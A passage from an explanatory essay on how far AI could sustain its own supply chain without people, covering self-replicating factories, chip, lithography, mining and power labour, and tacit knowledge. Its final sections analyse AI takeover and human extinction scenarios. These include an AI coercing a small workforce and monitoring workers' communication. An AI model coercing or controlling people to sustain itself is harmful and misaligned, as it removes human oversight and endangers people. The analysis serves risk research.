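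The team divided closure into three requirements. The factory must be able to make and assemble all its own parts (matter), generate enough power in the right form (energy), and control every process (information). It must also make each part in sufficient quantity and at sufficient speed. The robot industry shows why quantity and speed matter, because it can make every gearbox that a humanoid needs, but not yet enough of them for millions of robots.

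If such a factory can't make a part it needs, the designers add a machine that can, but that machine may need new kinds of part too. If the factory lacks 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines that make them add 500 more, which add another 250, and so on, the list ends at 2,000. It ends at 10,000 if each round adds 90% as many kinds as the last, and never ends if each round adds as many as the last. On Earth the list does end, because existing machines already make all the machines there are. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that nobody knows how small such a machine economy could be.

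Raw materials cause a similar problem. For each element, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to make a kilogram of itself:

soil needed = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil is 13.2% iron. If iron made up half the factory and the chemical plant recovered 93% of it, each kilogram of factory would require about 4 kg of soil. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil. If copper were just 1% of the factory, each kilogram of factory would require about 750 kg of soil at the same recovery rate.

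The whole factory needs as much soil as its most demanding element requires. The table shows the team's results for three possible compositions.

| Composition of the factory | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram at 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| Like US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Like the minerals people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Designed for the Moon | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases the factory would pass 90% closure with 2 to 14 kg of soil, but the rest would take 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% of the factory on the Moon and import the remainder. Engineers called these imports "vitamin parts", and they would be light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

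The soil figures don't apply to Earth, where geology has concentrated many rare elements into ores. With ore that is 0.5% copper, the same factory would need about 2 kg of ore per kilogram of its own mass, instead of 750 kg of soil. On Earth, the hardest parts to do without would more likely be those that are difficult to manufacture.

### When the imports stop

A factory that can make 96% of its own mass still needs imported parts to copy itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space arrived at figures of 90 to 96%, though for factories that made other products and didn't copy themselves. At 96%, a 100-ton factory would make 96 tons of each copy and import the other 4 tons, mostly chips and bearings. If deliveries stopped when it had 40 tons of these parts in a warehouse, it would have enough for ten more factories. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be eight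 after three years, with enough parts left to build only three more in the fourth. Growth would then stop, because the factories could still make 96% of each copy, but it wouldn't work without the imported parts.

If each factory needed only 0.4 tons of imports, the same warehouse would be enough for 100 copies. Growth would still stop in the seventh year, so cutting imports by a factor of ten adds only three years of doubling.

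The existing factories would also struggle to keep running, because every bearing used in a new machine would be one fewer for repairs. If a machine depends on one bearing that fails at random after five years on average, there is an even chance that it will stop within three and a half years. Most machines contain many bearings, so they would tend to stop sooner.

Even if deliveries continue, they have to grow as fast as the industry. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out that at 80% closure, a fifth of the mass of every new lunar factory would have to come from Earth. After the industry had doubled ten times, yearly deliveries would be about 1,000 times larger.

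Closure figures also depend heavily on what one counts. RepRap is a 3D printer that prints some of its own plastic parts. According to Jones and colleagues, it makes 48% of its parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but 13% including them. It doesn't make its own motors, and people have to assemble it. According to its website, the RepRap project expects future versions to make their own circuits but not the chips.

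The designers deliberately left the assembly to people. They compared the printer to a flower that needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. Owners would build more printers because the printer could also make useful things for them.

By 2010, about two and a half years after the machines began to spread, there were about 4,500 of them. Starting from one machine, that would mean doubling every two and a half months. That rate exaggerates how well the printers copied themselves, because the total includes related machines that can't make many of their own parts. Still, a machine with very low closure can multiply fast if people supply the parts it can't make, which is also how Ukraine's drone industry grew.

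### Making the chips last

A later plan for the Moon is designed to reach full closure gradually. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, modelled an industry that develops over six generations. The first weighs about 8 tonnes and includes excavators, small chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people could steer from Earth. It can't copy itself, but it builds a cruder second generation, which is 2.5 times as heavy because the local metal is poor.

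The third generation makes circuit boards but imports chips from Earth. The fourth builds lithography machines, still using imported chips, and the fifth uses those machines to make chips on the Moon. The share of electronics made locally rises from 90% in the third generation to 95%, 99% and finally 100%.

The slower version of the plan requires launching a total of only 12 tonnes from Earth over about 20 years, while the faster version requires 41 tonnes. If the Moon never makes its own chips, the launches keep growing exponentially, and Metzger and colleagues expect that within a few decades even tiny chips would become too expensive to send.

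The model is a spreadsheet of masses, power and production times. It can show that a lunar industry would have enough metal and electricity to build a lithography machine, but not that robots could build it. Metzger and colleagues assume that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines as easily as people do. They expect the first generation of the industry that makes chips to need only loosely supervised robots that learn about as well as a mouse. That seems very optimistic, given how many engineers chip factories employ today.

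The plan also has the advantage that its first lunar chips could be old-fashioned, because an excavator doesn't need a fast one. AI systems might not have this advantage, because an AI running on such chips would need far more of them and far more power.

### Nearly unmanned factories

A gap in information closure matters as much as a gap in matter closure. A factory that makes all its own parts but relies on people to direct it, or to repair what its robots can't, would fail Cotra's test. Freitas and Zachary (1981) noted that people could live in a lunar factory and help it reproduce, and that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". The world economy is an example of such a system.

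People were already trying to replace factory workers with machines. A Japanese government study in the 1970s imagined a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. In 1980 the robot maker Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", as Freitas and Zachary put it. FANUC expected the plant to make $70 million worth of goods in its first year with 100 supervisors, and $300 million worth within five years with 200 people.

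In that plan, output per person and the number of people both more than double. The AI industry could also become much more automated while depending on just as many people, for example if the labour needed per chip halved while the number of chips doubled.

Freitas and Gilbreath thought it highly unlikely that people would disappear from industry on Earth in the near term. They predicted that some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected, and that people would keep doing them because it was cheaper. Lee expects something similar 44 years later.

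### Following one AI chip back to the mine

The chip package that arrives at a data centre contains several pieces of silicon, typically one or two large processors next to stacks of memory chips, which come from other factories. The table traces the processor back through its supply chain. It describes typical plants, but companies divide the work differently.

| Step | What machines mostly do | What people still do |
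|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Place, bond and test the chips | Set up new products, clear faults, trace defects |
| Chip factory | Carry, process and measure the wafers | Repair the tools, work out why chips fail |
| Lithography machines | Cut, polish and measure parts | Assemble, install and service the machines |
| Wafers | Grow, slice and polish silicon crystals | Prepare furnaces, replace worn equipment |
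| Gases and chemicals | Run continuous processes | Maintain plants, handle deliveries |
| High-purity quartz | Crush, sort and purify rock | Drill, blast, repair machinery |

The chip factory is the most automated step. A wafer goes through hundreds of operations over roughly three months, and in a modern plant it travels between them in a sealed pod on an overhead rail, so people rarely touch it. Yet when TSMC planned three factories in Arizona for $65 billion, it expected them to employ about 6,000 people directly, or about 2,000 per factory. Most of the routine handling is already automated, as Lee suspected, so the remaining jobs are mainly those that earlier automation couldn't do.

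**Lithography.** Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The machines produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the lasers. ASML has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers but delivers only a few dozen of these machines a year.

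That makes lithography machines a poor target for ordinary automation. A company needs to make something like millions of phones to afford a special robot for every screw, and a lithography company makes about 50 enormous machines a year and keeps changing the design. Automating its work would probably have to wait for general-purpose robots with very good hands. Cotra's expectation that such robots will take over the less common jobs therefore matters as much for lithography as for mining.

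**Wafers and gases.** Wafer makers melt purified silicon in a crucible and slowly pull a single crystal from the melt. Chip factories also need extremely pure gases. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, two Ukrainian companies supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers used in their lasers. Both stopped production, but chip factories kept running by drawing on stocks, recycling gas and using other suppliers.

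The loss of an important supplier didn't stop the chain, which gives some support to the case for fast automation. But people found the replacements, negotiated the contracts and adjusted the equipment. An automated chain would have to handle such surprises as well as its normal work.

The purest natural quartz is mostly used to make the crucibles in which silicon is melted, because impurities in a crucible would get into the silicon. Much of this quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production there in September 2024, and it restarted within weeks, once crews had repaired the damage and restored power. A mine can therefore depend on road builders and electricians who are not counted among its staff.

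### Power plants and mines

The number of people who run a power plant depends mostly on its type. A nuclear reactor usually needs 500 to 800 permanent staff, according to the US industry, and hundreds of temporary workers when it refuels. A large gas plant may need a few dozen. Many dams and solar farms have nobody on site most of the time, and operators in a remote control room monitor several of them.

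An AI could reduce its need for people considerably by choosing solar power. Someone would still have to repair power lines after storms and replace failed inverters, which turn a panel's direct current into the alternating current that grids use. This work is irregular and spread over a wide area, so it is more like Lee's example of telephone poles than like factory work. Solar power also moves some of the labour to the factories that make panels and batteries.

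Mining has some of the best examples of autonomous heavy machinery. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008 and has since added driverless trains. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, supervise both. Keeping a driver in one truck for all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays, so a mine with 50 driverless trucks needs at least 210 fewer drivers.

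Mechanics still service the trucks, change their tyres and repair the crushers. Iron ore mining is also well suited to automation, because large open pits have wide roads and the trucks repeat the same trips for years. A narrow underground mine is harder to automate, and a small quartz mine may not produce enough to pay for the equipment.

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies could buy suppliers that were slow to automate. That is plausible for a specialised firm that sells mainly to chipmakers. It would be much harder with thousands of firms at once, or with a copper mine that sells almost all its output to other industries.

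### Tacit knowledge

Even with good enough robots, AI systems would have to know what to do with them. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee described thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as which settings keep a machine from developing a certain problem. He therefore thinks restarting the chip factories without these people could take decades.

Cotra suggests that AI could learn from the workers beforehand or by trial and error afterwards. Learning from the workers requires employers to record the right things. Chip factories already collect huge amounts of data from their machines, but that data doesn't capture a technician's feel for a sticking valve. Trial and error doesn't depend on such records, but it takes time, during which the factories might deteriorate.

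Trial and error is slow in chip-making because a wafer takes about three months to finish. If an AI needed 20 full attempts to get a process working, each depending on the results of the last, it would take five years however fast the AI could think. Engineers shorten this by testing a few steps at a time and running many experiments in parallel, and an AI could do the same. The delay would be worse if several parts of the supply chain failed at once, since nobody can test a lithography machine without wafers.

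Cotra and Lee also discussed attempts to build chip factories in the US. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, said a lack of trained people always comes up as an obstacle. Lee thought the main problem might be transferring expertise that is hard to write down, though he also said Taiwanese workers may be more willing to work night shifts.

TSMC's first Arizona factory is the best test so far. The company announced it in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying there weren't enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions disputed that there was a shortage. The factory began volume production in late 2024, and TSMC said the share of working chips was comparable to that at its factories in Taiwan.

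The knowledge did move to another country within about four years of the start of construction, which counts against the idea that it is permanently tied to a few places. But TSMC trained American engineers in Taiwan for months and sent Taiwanese staff to work beside them in Arizona, and the suppliers' specialists were available throughout. In Lee's thought experiment, all of these teachers are gone. The Arizona factory supports Cotra's claim that newcomers can learn the work from those who do it, but it is almost no evidence of how long it would take to learn it from textbooks and idle machines.

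Delays at American chip factories are also weak evidence about tacit knowledge in general, because a shortage of customers or money can delay a factory as much as a shortage of experts can. Intel has made chips in the US for decades, yet it postponed its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, mainly to match its spending to demand.

A better test would be for a factory to replace its maintenance staff with AI and robots but keep the old staff on call. The AI would have learned the job if the calls eventually stopped, but if a few kept coming, the staff would still know something it didn't. The test would also show whether employers were recording the right things.

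### How many people AI depends on

Cotra would like to measure AI self-sufficiency with a number instead of a yes or no. She asks how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and "how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Her guess for today is tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. She also wants a map of the supply chain, starting with how automated TSMC and the power supply are.

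The number of people an AI would still need matters for takeover as well as extinction. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would need a functioning society, with shops, hospitals and schools, and would have to persuade or control most of it. If it needed only a few thousand, it might manage with people it had coerced or who sided with it willingly. Cotra thinks such scenarios would become far more plausible at that point. A smaller workforce might also find it easier to act together, but only if the workers could talk without the AI listening.

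To fall from 20 million to 2,000 within ten years, the number would have to halve about every nine months. The fall might not be steady, because specialised machines would remove jobs one at a time, whereas a capable general-purpose robot could remove thousands of different jobs in a short period.

The lower numbers are hard to reach because the supply chain is spread over so many sites. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers, and if each had just one post that a person had to fill around the clock, those posts would take 21,000 people. Some of those firms sell things an AI could do without, and some posts need only a day shift. But the suppliers have their own suppliers, and the chain also includes mines, ports and power stations. An AI could get by with a few thousand people only if most sites had no staff, or if it moved production to far fewer sites.

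Nobody appears to have published the map Cotra wants. Input-output tables like Binder's could give a first estimate, because statistical agencies also record how many people each industry employs. In an invented example with two industries, chipmakers sell $1 billion worth of chips, employ one person for every $500,000 of sales, and spend 40% of their revenue on supplies. Their suppliers employ one person for every $200,000 of sales and spend 30% of their revenue on goods from each other.

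The chipmakers employ 2,000 people. The suppliers have to sell $400 million to the chipmakers and also sell to each other, so their total sales are $400 million ÷ (1 − 0.3), or $571 million. They therefore employ about 2,860 people, which brings the total to roughly 4,860. Leaving out the suppliers would miss more than half of the people involved.

But this method counts the labour that goes into chips, which isn't the same as the number of people the AIs need. If a mine employs 500 people and sells 1% of its output to chipmakers, the method counts only five of them. The mine couldn't run with five people, so the estimate is too low there. It is too high where companies employ salespeople, lawyers or extra staff for growth, since AIs that only had to keep themselves running could do without them. It also leaves out the farmers, doctors and teachers the workers depend on.

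A proper map of the supply chain would have to go site by site and record, for each job, whether a machine could already do it, how long a replacement would take to train, and how long the job could go unfilled before production stopped. Production might stop within minutes without grid operators, within days without a chip factory's repair staff, and perhaps only after months without quartz miners, when the stocks of crucibles ran out.
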